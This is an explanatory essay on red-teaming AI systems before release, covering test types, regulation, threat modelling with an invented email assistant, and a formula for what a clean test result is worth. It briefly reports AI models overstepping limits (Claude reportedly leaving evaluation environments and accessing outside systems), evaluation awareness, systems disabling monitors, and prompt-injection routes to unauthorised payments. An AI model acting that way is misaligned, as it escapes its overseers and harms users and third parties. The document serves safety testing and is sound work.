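# Adversarial testing before an AI release: choosing the threats, reading the results and deciding whether to launch

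## What a pre-release adversarial test is and what it is asked to settle

An adversarial test of an AI system, often called red teaming, is an attempt to make the system fail in a harmful way. Testers act as an attacker or a careless user, or they give the system a task and watch whether it does harm that nobody asked for. Ordinary product tests measure how well a system serves people who want it to work, whereas adversarial testers look for failures and have to decide beforehand which ones matter.

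Companies run adversarial tests before a release because some launches are hard to reverse. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one after others have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. So shortly before launch, a group of people has to decide whether to release the system, and the test results are a large part of their evidence.

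### Three tests under one name

A 2023 American executive order, quoted by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, defined red teaming broadly as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and limitations. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) described it more narrowly, as examining a system the way an adversary would to see how someone could compromise or misuse it. Only the American definition covers failures that occur without an adversary. In practice, people use the term for three different tests, and a reviewer needs to know which of them produced a given result.

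A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. A safeguard is any measure against harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, adding a filter, limiting who gets access, or requiring a person to confirm an action. Testers remove safeguards because a refusal hides what the model can do. For example, scientists helped assess how well o1, a family of OpenAI models from 2024 that reason at length before they answer, could develop protocols for biology experiments, and where the models fell short. A reviewer can learn from such a result how much capability needs safeguarding, but not how well the safeguards work. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it handles severe risks, treats the capability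 found in one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

In a safeguard test, the system has the safeguards that the company plans to ship, and testers try to get past them. With DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, outside testers found that a category of requests, which Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system. The open question was whether the defences held, not whether an image generator could draw such pictures. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should withhold. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user.

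A behaviour test examines what a model does unprompted. When testers tried the spoken-conversation feature of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's own voice. No attacker was involved, and a tester who only tried to force forbidden answers out of the model could easily have missed it. Unprompted behaviour is a more serious concern now that models act on computers as well as talk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed four cases in which Claude got out of an evaluation environment onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. Behaviour tests are more vulnerable than the other two kinds to evaluation awareness, in which a model may recognise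 that it is being tested and act differently because of it.

The British document drew a similar distinction in 2023. It listed dangerous capabilities separately from "controllability issues", meaning a model's propensity to use its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want.

Confusing these tests can make a launch decision too strict or too lenient. A reviewer who reads a capability result as a forecast of public harm will be too strict, because a model that scores alarmingly well may still be fit to release behind safeguards that hold. The opposite error, which is probably more common and worse, is to conclude that a model is harmless because it refused nearly everything the testers tried. That result shows only that the refusals held against those testers, and the capability remains if someone later steals the weights and removes the safeguards. Even good results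 on both tests don't show whether the model will take access nobody gave it during a long task for an honest user.

### From a finished model to a launch

The decision process starts with a threat model, which is a written account of who or what could cause which harm, by which route, and with what access and resources. For each area of testing, Ahmad and colleagues suggest starting from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The threat model then shapes the scope of the test, meaning the threats, system version and conditions that the test includes. Coverage, by contrast, is the share of the serious threats the system will really face that falls within that scope. A company can look up the scope in its test plan but can only estimate the coverage, since the system will face some threats that nobody wrote down.

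Testers then run the test and, for attacks, often report an attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the total. This rate means little unless they define what counts as an attempt. Someone summarizes the findings for the people deciding whether to launch, who will not read every transcript. The company may add a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers usually publish some of this material in a system card, a report on testing and safeguards released with the model.

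The summary goes to a release review, the meeting or process in which named people decide whether and how to launch. Before testing began, they may have set blocking criteria, which are results that stop the release until someone resolves them. They also judge residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's framework follows roughly this process. The company identifies risk scenarios through threat modelling, runs evaluations on them, adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. If that risk exceeds the level the company accepts, it does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce the risk. OpenAI also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Each company decides who sits in the review and who makes the final decision.

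The review can end in four ways:

- Launch. The company releases the system as planned.
- Launch with limits. The company restricts who can use the system or what it can do. Anthropic gave access to its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and in June 2026 added another 150 organisations, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- Delay. The company holds the system back until it has fixed a problem or filled a gap in the evidence.
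- Stop. The company does not release this system.

A delay and a stop can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a pause with no end date counts as a delay only if the model eventually ships. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that in late November 2026 the leaders of both companies pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that had not met their safety standards.

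### History: from war games to language models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency formed red teams that played the attacker against classified computer systems, and by the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to test their own security in much the same way. After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red teams with a somewhat different job, which was to challenge the department's plans and shared assumptions.

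AI developers adopted mainly the first half. OpenAI has used outside testers for launches of its most capable models since DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023, it prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and signs of autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew the term red teaming. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point. Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers now look for flaws in a model that already exists, when a red team should also have questioned whether to build it and how it would work among the people and systems around it. They have a point, but a release review is badly placed to act on it because the model is finished by the time the review meets.

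### What the law and public commitments require

The clearest duty to test comes from the EU AI Act. *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", and to assess and mitigate the risks they find. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A general-purpose model can serve as the basis for many different AI systems. Systemic risk, as the Act defines it, comes from the high-impact capabilities of such models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk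 if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations; the threshold is under review.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it does not set a score, a minimum number of attempts or a list of attacks that a model has to withstand. Some of the detail comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code is optional, but a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard has to show another adequate means of compliance. A company that declines the Code therefore still has to do the testing.

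OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to satisfy the Code, shows how a company sets a pass mark when the law does not supply one. OpenAI defines its own tiers of risk. A model in the top tier for cyber offence, for example, can use suitable tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" that takes in evaluation results, expert testing and how sound the evaluations were. For harmful manipulation, one of the document's four categories of severe risk, OpenAI has no settled tiers, and it expects monitoring after launch to be more useful than evaluation before it. That may well be right for influence campaigns, which unfold in public and over time, but a reviewer could then find nothing in a pre-release summary about a risk that OpenAI itself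 lists as severe.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and regulates testing less directly. Its central provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, use outside assessors, and review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. By launch, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. The section never mentions adversarial testing by name. A developer that promises red teaming in its framework has to carry it out and may not make materially false statements about having done so, but it sets its own thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer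 as lead writer, describes a design in which government trusts companies to choose their risk practices and disclose the evidence, and has the means to check. An analysis for the California Legislature records that an amendment cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, so a large developer probably worries more about the embarrassment of breaking a published promise than about the fine.

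New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require safety frameworks and transparency reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's guide for businesses, *United States*. These audits check compliance, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework without judging whether the framework was strict enough.

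There are no binding federal requirements so far. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend), an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Under the Accord, companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which behaviour tests would check. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine points out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

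An executive order of June 2026 had already set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, again voluntary for developers (*Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August the White House was declining to publish the evaluation framework it had reviewed with the companies, according to Nolan's Fortune newsletter (2026). The public therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes a pass mark.

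Two proposals could change this. Senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 18 November 2026, California's governor released recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing through development and deployment (Random Lengths News, 2026, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*).

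For now, a reviewer in Europe or California works under a legal duty but has no published rule for deciding whether a result is good enough. The company chose the thresholds and the scope, and its testers, perhaps with outside help, produced the summary the reviewer reads. The reviewer has to work out what the result supports concluding about this launch.

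## Writing the threat model

A test result applies only to the threats the testers tried to reproduce, so somebody has to choose those threats before testing starts. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed current practice in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and concluded that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They think developers should consider unintended use and foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Automated tools can send a model thousands of hostile prompts, but they cannot decide which kinds of failure to look for, according to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

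### What AI red teams tend to skip

Computer security teams have long experience of writing threat models, and AI testers compare badly with them in published papers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about cyber red teaming, in which testers attack an organisation's computers and networks with its permission. It charts which stages of the work each group described. None of the AI papers reported the pre-engagement stage, when a cyber team and its host agree on the scope, the threat model and the rules. The AI papers also left out scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities and exploiting the ordinary software around the model. All 99 described an attack on an AI component, which none of the 69 cyber papers did.

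These counts are based only on publications. A researcher who writes up a new jailbreak has little reason to describe the planning meeting, and company red teams may well do more preparation than they report. Even so, such omissions alone probably don't explain a count of zero out of 99.

Sinha and colleagues write that when testers skip the planning, some attack only the model and overlook an easier path to the same harm, and others imagine an attacker without checking how real attackers behave. Critics of jailbreak research complain, for instance, that researchers chase small gains in attack success rate on content that anyone could find with a web search. Sinha's group proposes that testers copy the cyber teams by writing an explicit threat model and sticking to it, building profiles of attackers from evidence about real incidents, and spending their limited time where the risk and the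 likelihood of exploitation are highest. Speculative threat models are still acceptable, especially in research, if they have some grounding in reality.

Some researchers object that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that cyber security's habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or in the code around it, and that components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Their reply seems right for a product that can send mail or move money, since much of the damage would happen through ordinary software. It is less convincing for harms that involve no attacker, because cyber teams have less to teach about those.

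### Filling in the fields

The parts of a threat model are easier to follow with a case. The launch described here is invented, and so are all its details. A company is about to release an assistant to 200,000 users. The assistant reads a user's email, sends mail for the user and pays invoices. The invented company lists three threats:

- T1: an outsider plants instructions in an email to trigger a payment. This is a prompt injection.
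- T2: a user wants the assistant to write phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money.
- T3: the assistant exceeds its authority during a long task, with no attacker involved.

The company fills in eight fields for each of them.

| Field (invented launch) | T1: planted email | T2: phishing request | T3: exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Outsider without an account | Registered user | No attacker; the assistant itself |
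| Aim | A payment to the outsider | Messages that deceive other people | None beyond finishing the user's task |
| Resources and skill | Able to copy a published attack | Little skill | The assistant's own abilities and tools |
| Access | Can email the user | Own account, many tries | The user's mailbox and payment permissions |
| Route | Assistant reads the email, follows the planted text and pays | User asks, assistant writes, messages go out | Task hits an obstacle, assistant takes a step the user did not allow |
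| Harm | User loses money; attack may work on many users | Recipients lose passwords or money | Unwanted payments or mail |
| Safeguards assumed | Training to ignore instructions in email; filter on incoming mail | Training to refuse; filter on what the assistant writes | Limits on what the assistant may do |
| Without this system | Outsider has to deceive a person | User writes the messages or finds another tool | Threat does not arise |

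The actor and the aim determine what counts as a successful attack. In T1 the outsider wants money, so a tester who only gets the assistant to behave oddly has not reproduced the threat. The entry "malicious users" would be too vague, because a tester has to imitate a specific attacker.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful scale for attackers' resources and skill. The framework, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, covers models whose weights anyone can download. The lowest tier is ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Above them are skilled developers who can adjust a model on modest hardware, then professional teams with the engineering capacity to retrain it fully, and finally actors with money, data and computing power comparable to the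 developer's. People in one tier can also help those in another. For example, a professional team can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then use without any skill. Similarly, once somebody posts a working attack on a hosted product, others can copy it, which is why the T1 entry describes an outsider who can copy an attack and need not invent one.

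Access includes how often the actor can try and what they can see. The user in T2 sees every refusal and can rephrase at once. The outsider in T1 probably cannot see how the assistant reacted, so they will learn more slowly. A test that gives both actors unlimited attempts and full feedback would make the outsider look stronger than a real one. Testers may do this to be cautious, but they should record it.

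Authors often describe the route too hastily, although testers depend on it most. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers break each route into separate steps that they can measure, as nuclear and aviation engineers already do. Those engineers draw event trees, which start from something going wrong and follow the consequences forward, and fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its possible causes. An event tree suits T1, in which an email arrives, the assistant reads it, the assistant treats the planted text as an instruction, and a payment leaves the account. A safeguard can break this sequence at any step. A fault tree that starts from a payment the user never wanted would lead the author to T3 as well as T1.

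The author records under "harm" who loses what, how many people it could happen to and whether anyone can undo it. For the most serious harms, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Nothing in the invented launch comes near that, so the company needs a smaller scale of its own. That scale should still account for repeated harm, because all 200,000 users depend on the same model and an email that works against one of them may work against many.

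The author also has to name the safeguards assumed in the threat model, since capability evaluations and safeguard tests differ in how they handle them. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's 2026 account of how it handles catastrophic risks, staff first rate the risk of a model without safeguards. Before deployment, they assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place, usually through another threat-modelling exercise.

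It is easy to forget what the actor could do without the system, but this can considerably change the estimate of harm. A user who wants phishing messages can write them by hand or use another chatbot, so T2 adds less harm than it seems to. Specialists call this added harm marginal risk. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily, but they note that most evaluations still don't compare models with such baselines.

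However, if every developer measures its new model against what is already on the market, each release raises the baseline for the next, and total risk can climb even though each step looks small. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A baseline fixed at one date would prevent it, but might hold back a careful developer while less careful competitors went ahead. The Forum's members have not settled which baseline to use. For a single product launch, it is probably sensible to record how the model compares both with today's tools and with those available at a fixed earlier date.

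### When there is no attacker

T3 fits the fields awkwardly, and an author who considers only malicious actors will leave it out. The Frontier Model Forum defines threat modelling as anticipating how "various threat actors might leverage frontier AI" to cause harm. Read literally, this definition excludes T3, although the Forum lists dangerous autonomous behaviour among its main areas of concern. Tse and colleagues use the broader idea of a threat source, which can be an attacker, a misaligned model, biased training data, human error or a failed connection between systems.

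Sinha and colleagues compare a misaligned system to an insider threat, a person who misuses legitimate access. In 2025 they judged that such systems had so far posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. That judgement came before the incidents that Anthropic has disclosed with Claude. The comparison fits the access that the assistant in T3 has, which includes the user's mailbox and payment permissions, but it is a poor guide to motive because an assistant can do damage while pursuing exactly the task it received. For example, an assistant asked to clear a backlog might pay an invoice that the user wanted to check first.

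So a T3 entry describes a situation instead of the person described in a T1 entry. It should state the task, how long it runs, which permissions the assistant holds and what obstacle makes it useful to overstep them. It should also define the assistant's authority. Suppose a user asks the assistant to sort out last month's invoices and it emails a supplier to dispute a charge. Some users would call that initiative and others would be furious. Without a written rule, testers will disagree about whether they have seen a failure.

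Loss of control over an AI system is the more extreme version of this problem. Meta's staff look for failures in a few means of control that many routes to catastrophe would have to pass through, such as the ability to evaluate a system before deployment and to monitor it in operation. They don't try to list every possible catastrophe, since many may be unforeseeable. In one of Meta's scenarios, a system's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour after release, and in another, a system disables its monitors. The invented company could apply the same idea on a small scale by taking each limit on its assistant in turn and considering how the assistant might cross it.

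### Finding the steps where the system matters

Most routes to harm include many steps that an AI system hardly affects. Testers who spend their time on those steps can collect a lot of data but learn little about how the system changes the risk.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation company Pattern Labs, suggests looking for capabilities that remove a bottleneck for the actor, handle the hardest part of the work, or let the actor operate on a much larger scale. The paper starts from the decision that the evaluation has to inform and narrows down from there. In its running example, a decision-maker must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, and is concerned only with developers employed at those facilities. These developers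 can already program and know the site, so help with programming or with researching the target from outside makes no critical difference. They lack the skill to spread from one machine to others inside the network, so the evaluation should concentrate on that.

For the invented launch, this method changes how T2 should be tested. Almost anyone can write one phishing message, but writing thousands, each fitted to its recipient, takes a person a very long time, and an assistant with access to a mailbox would help most with that. Meta's scam scenario also focuses on scale, describing the danger that automation makes it much cheaper to target victims, write to them and move the money. A tester who only checks whether the assistant will write a single phishing email is therefore measuring the step where it makes the least difference. In T1, by contrast, anyone can send an email, and the attack's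 success depends almost entirely on whether the assistant treats the planted text as an instruction.

Judgements like these can be wrong. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report on industry practice, describes two ways to check them. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name the missing skills that keep people from causing the harm, and testers check whether the model supplies them. This is only as good as the experts' opinion about the bottleneck. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of the scenario, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. The simulation doesn't depend on identifying the bottleneck correctly, but it needs realistic conditions and enough participants to detect a difference. Teams often begin with a bottleneck assessment and run a simulation if the model supplies every skill the experts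 named.

For a consumer product, a small simulation may be affordable. The invented company could ask volunteers to write phishing messages to fictional recipients, with and without the assistant, and compare how long they took. It would then know whether it was right to consider T2 a minor threat.

### Where developers begin

Threat modellers can start from a disaster and work out how AI might contribute, or start from something a model can do and work out what harm could follow. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two. Its survey of members' practices also lists their methods, which include forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops for AI researchers and specialists in fields such as biosecurity, crisis role-playing exercises, and the history of comparable technologies. Members reserve their strictest procedures for risks that a model makes worse than existing tools do,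 that are severe and large in scale, that have a credible (even if unlikely) path to harm, and that strike quickly or cannot be reversed.

Meta starts from outcomes. Its staff first define a catastrophic outcome, then write threat scenarios that could lead to it, then identify the capabilities each scenario would require, and finally choose evaluations for those capabilities. The argument for this order is that the disasters a company wants to prevent change more slowly than the abilities of its models. The company includes a risk only if it meets four conditions:

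- Plausible: staff can trace a causal path to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that they can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the effects would be devastating and on a large scale.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools, without general-purpose AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage is immediate, or no feasible measure could put it right.

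These are close to the Forum's criteria, but the requirement for a scenario that staff can simulate goes further. It keeps the list practical, but it can also exclude a serious danger because nobody has worked out how to test for it. Meta partly addresses this by naming some possible catastrophes that need more research before it can measure them. It sends harms that fail the conditions, for example because they unfold gradually, to its other safety processes.

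None of the invented threats would meet these conditions as written. A stolen payment is not a catastrophe, and T2 resembles Meta's scam scenario only if someone runs it on an enormous scale. A company that builds a product on another developer's model therefore can't rely on that developer's threat model alone, because the developer was mostly worried about different threats.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Lab, describes each risk under three headings: the deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For cyber attacks, the environments range from anonymous criminal servers to secret state operations, and the sources range from attackers who want to automate cheap attacks to organisations with state backing. Giving the environment its own heading is an advantage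 over Meta's sequence. The same model poses different risks in a chat window and in a mailbox where it has permission to pay bills, and a writer who has to fill in the environment is less likely to miss this.

The Lab also applied the headings to a single test, a set of forty exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The environment is a closed-off computer with security tools and internet access, and the threat source is an attacker with some knowledge who targets publicly known vulnerabilities. The test leaves out the state-backed organisation from the wider threat model, which has a private store of unknown flaws. That is reasonable for one experiment, but a reviewer who sees only the heading "cyber offence" and a good result could easily assume that the test covered both attackers.

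In the same report, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks. The test scores were not enough to establish how dangerous the models were, and the lab said that any further claim would need detailed threat modelling.

Tse and colleagues add a fourth heading, societal resilience, for how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. They recommend an overall judgement and offer no formula for combining the four. So whether a model is acceptable could change from year to year as defences strengthen or weaken.

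For the invented assistant, starting from the outcome "money has gone" leads to T1 and T3, and starting from the capability "writes convincing email" leads to T2. The environment heading makes it clear that anyone in the world can put text in front of this assistant by emailing its user, which readers could otherwise miss in all three entries.

### Ranking threats and leaving some out

Campos and colleagues want developers to prioritize the most severe and most probable scenarios. They eventually want to express acceptable risk as a number, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity over a period of time. Aviation already does roughly this. The American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI developers have no comparable record of past failures to calculate from, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the few numbers they use often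 come from expert opinion. For now, it is usually more honest to rank risks as high, medium or low and give a written reason.

In the invented launch, T1 ranks highest because the outsider needs little skill and no account, the loss is direct, and the attack could work on many users. The order of the other two is less clear. Somebody will certainly try T2, but the assistant may add little to what that person could do without it. Nobody knows how often T3 will happen, which is a reason to test it thoroughly, because the results could change the company's mind. More evidence that people want phishing messages would not.

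No team can test everything, but Campos and colleagues set a strict standard for leaving out a known risk. A developer may exclude one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must justify and document the decision. Few exclusions in practice would meet this standard. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse than keeping a model proprietary. This reason only compares two ways of releasing a model, and loss of control could be a grave risk under both. The exclusion is still good in that readers can see the reason and dispute it, and Tse and colleagues promise to add the risk if the evidence changes.

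A list of threats can also get shorter without anyone deciding that a danger has passed. Shanghai AI Lab assessed seven areas of risk in 2025. Its 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, assesses five and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion between AI systems. A risk may be dropped because it has faded, because another team has taken it over or because the testers put their effort elsewhere, and readers can tell which only if the reason is written down.

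The invented company leaves out insider tampering, such as an employee changing the assistant's payment settings. A person with that access could do the damage without deceiving the assistant, so attacks on the assistant would reveal little, and the company's security team already tests staff access separately. The exclusion fails the strict standard because nobody has shown that insider tampering is negligible. It is still defensible if the separate tests really take place, which a reviewer can check with one phone call. The company's reason would weaken if it later let outside contractors change the assistant's settings, and it would then have to review the threat again. Gekker's group made the opposite choice in their infrastructure example and included only insider threats, because their decision-maker faced a different decision.

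If the company didn't mention insider tampering in the threat model, a reviewer might assume that testers had looked for it and found nothing. Recording why the company excluded it prevents that misunderstanding, but every serious threat left out of scope still reduces coverage.

### Leaving room for the unexpected

A good objection to listing threats in advance is that testers look for what is on the list. The more carefully a company defines T1, T2 and T3, the less reason its testers have to look for a fourth problem, especially if their manager counts successes against those three. For similar reasons, Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to draw on several disciplines and look for emergent risks. For example, a list of attackers and their aims would have missed GPT-4o's voice imitation.

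Campos and colleagues respond by keeping the list and adding open-ended red teaming, in which testers can look for risks outside the predefined categories. They want both company staff and outside groups to do it, with suitable expertise and enough time and access. They insist that testers follow a systematic method for exploring the system. Companies should also promise not to interfere with or suppress what outsiders find.

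One example of a missed risk is long context, the ability of newer models to take in very large amounts of text at once. Someone assessing biological risk might have assumed that a model could help only with knowledge it had picked up in training. Once users could supply a long document, a model could also help with knowledge it had just read. The assessment then needed revising because its assumption about how an attacker could use the model was false, even though the attackers and their aims were the same.

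This is better than dropping the list, since testers without one tend to focus on whatever is easiest to break. But open-ended work competes for the same hours as the listed threats, and a team under deadline pressure will be tempted to cut it first, because nobody can point to a specific threat that went untested as a result. Testers who wrote the list are also likely to miss threats it leaves out, which is a good reason to give part of the open-ended work to outsiders.

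New entries can also come from published research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses, all of which Meta uses, though it says it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario. Some members of the Frontier Model Forum study how people use a model after its release, or consult experts in fields their current list doesn't cover.

Many of these leads will prove trivial, so Campos and colleagues suggest sorting them in stages and fully analyzing only those that remain. In the invented launch, a serious finding from open-ended testing would become T4, with the same eight fields as the other threats. The company would then have to decide whether to test it properly before releasing the assistant to 200,000 people.

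## Why the threat model limits what a test can show

If testers find no serious flaw, either the system has none or they missed one. They may have searched the right area badly, or the flaw may lie outside the scope of the test. More effort within that scope can make up for a bad search, but it won't find a flaw outside it.

### What a clean result is worth

The calculation uses three quantities:

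- p is the chance, before testing, that the system has a serious flaw.
- c is the chance that such a flaw, if it exists, lies within the scope of the test. This is coverage treated as a probability, which assumes that every serious threat is equally likely to be the one with the flaw.
- d is the chance that the test finds the flaw if it lies within scope.

Testers expose an existing flaw only if it is in scope and they find it, which has a chance of cd. So a flawed system passes with a chance of 1 − cd, while a sound system always passes. The chance that a system is flawed and also passes is p(1 − cd). The chance that a system passes at all, flawed or not, is 1 − pcd. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a system has a serious flaw even though its test was clean:

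p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

Suppose the invented company believes its email assistant has a 40% chance of having a serious flaw (p = 0.4). Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 400 would have a serious flaw and 600 would not. If coverage is wide (c = 0.9) and the search is good (d = 0.8), testers catch 288 of the 400 flawed systems. The other 112 pass, as do the 600 sound ones, so 112 of the 712 systems that pass, or about 16%, are flawed. The table compares this with two tests of narrow coverage.

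| Invented test, p = 0.4 | Flawed systems caught | Flawed systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance of a flaw after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9, d = 0.8 | 288 | 112 | 712 | about 16% |
| c = 0.3, d = 0.8 | 96 | 304 | 904 | about 34% |
| c = 0.3, d = 1 | 120 | 280 | 880 | about 32% |

With narrow coverage, a clean result lowers the company's estimated chance of a flaw from 40% to 34%, which should hardly change anyone's mind about a launch. A perfect search would lower it by only two more points. The company could get the same improvement by widening coverage from 0.3 to 0.375 without searching any better. Running the same test again wouldn't help much either, because 280 of the 304 flawed systems that passed have their flaw outside the scope.

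The chance that a flaw remains after a clean test depends on c and d only through their product, so wide coverage can't make up for a bad search. With full coverage and d = 0.8, that chance is still about 12%. There is more reason to doubt an estimate of coverage, mainly because coverage is harder to check. A company can estimate d by planting known flaws in a system and counting how many the testers find, but it can't estimate c this way because it can't plant a threat that nobody has thought of.

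A test result can be similarly limited when a safeguard works well but doesn't apply everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats lacked one of the company's main protections against biological misuse. Even if testers had shown that the filters stopped every dangerous request, that result would not have covered chats that never went through them.

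### Where the formula breaks down

The formula allows for one flaw at most. If every flawed system had two, a clean result from the narrow test with d = 0.8 would leave a 28% chance that the system is flawed, rather than 34%, because testers would have two opportunities to find a flaw. But this assumes that each flaw is inside or outside the scope independently of the other, and someone who forgot one threat has probably forgotten similar ones too. If the two flaws are always both inside the scope or both outside it, the chance falls only to about 32%.

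In the simple calculation, a company that finds and fixes the flaw has a sound system. A real system may still have other flaws after the repair, and finding one flaw is a reason for the company to raise its estimate of p.

The formula also assumes no false alarms, such as a tester mistaking a legitimate payment for a theft. Suppose a tenth of tests raise a false alarm, on sound and flawed systems alike. A clean result is then exactly as informative as before, because false alarms remove the same share of each group from the systems that would otherwise pass. But failed tests become less reliable. With narrow coverage and d = 0.8, about a third would come from systems with nothing seriously wrong, so testers need to reproduce a failure before anyone relies on it.

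A bigger problem is that c and d are guesses. d depends on the number of attempts, among other things, and it falls if a model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. If the invented company thinks c is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, it can use the average, 0.6, and with d = 0.8 it gets a 26% chance of a flaw after a clean test. The 26% figure is a fair summary of the company's beliefs, but it may be far from the truth.

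The starting estimate p is also a guess, and a low one can disguise a poor test. A company that starts at 10% ends at about 8% after the narrow test. This looks safer than the 16% in the table, but the company had nearly all of that confidence before testing began. A reviewer would be sensible to ask for the estimate, and the reasons for it, before the results come in.

For these reasons, nobody should present the percentages to a release review as measurements. They are more useful for comparing test plans. A manager choosing between another week of attacks on T1 (the planted email) and a first week on T3 (the assistant exceeding its authority) can use rough values to see which week would make a clean result more informative. But the formula counts every serious flaw equally, so the manager can't use it to judge whether a T1 or a T3 flaw would do more damage.

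### What a failed test proves

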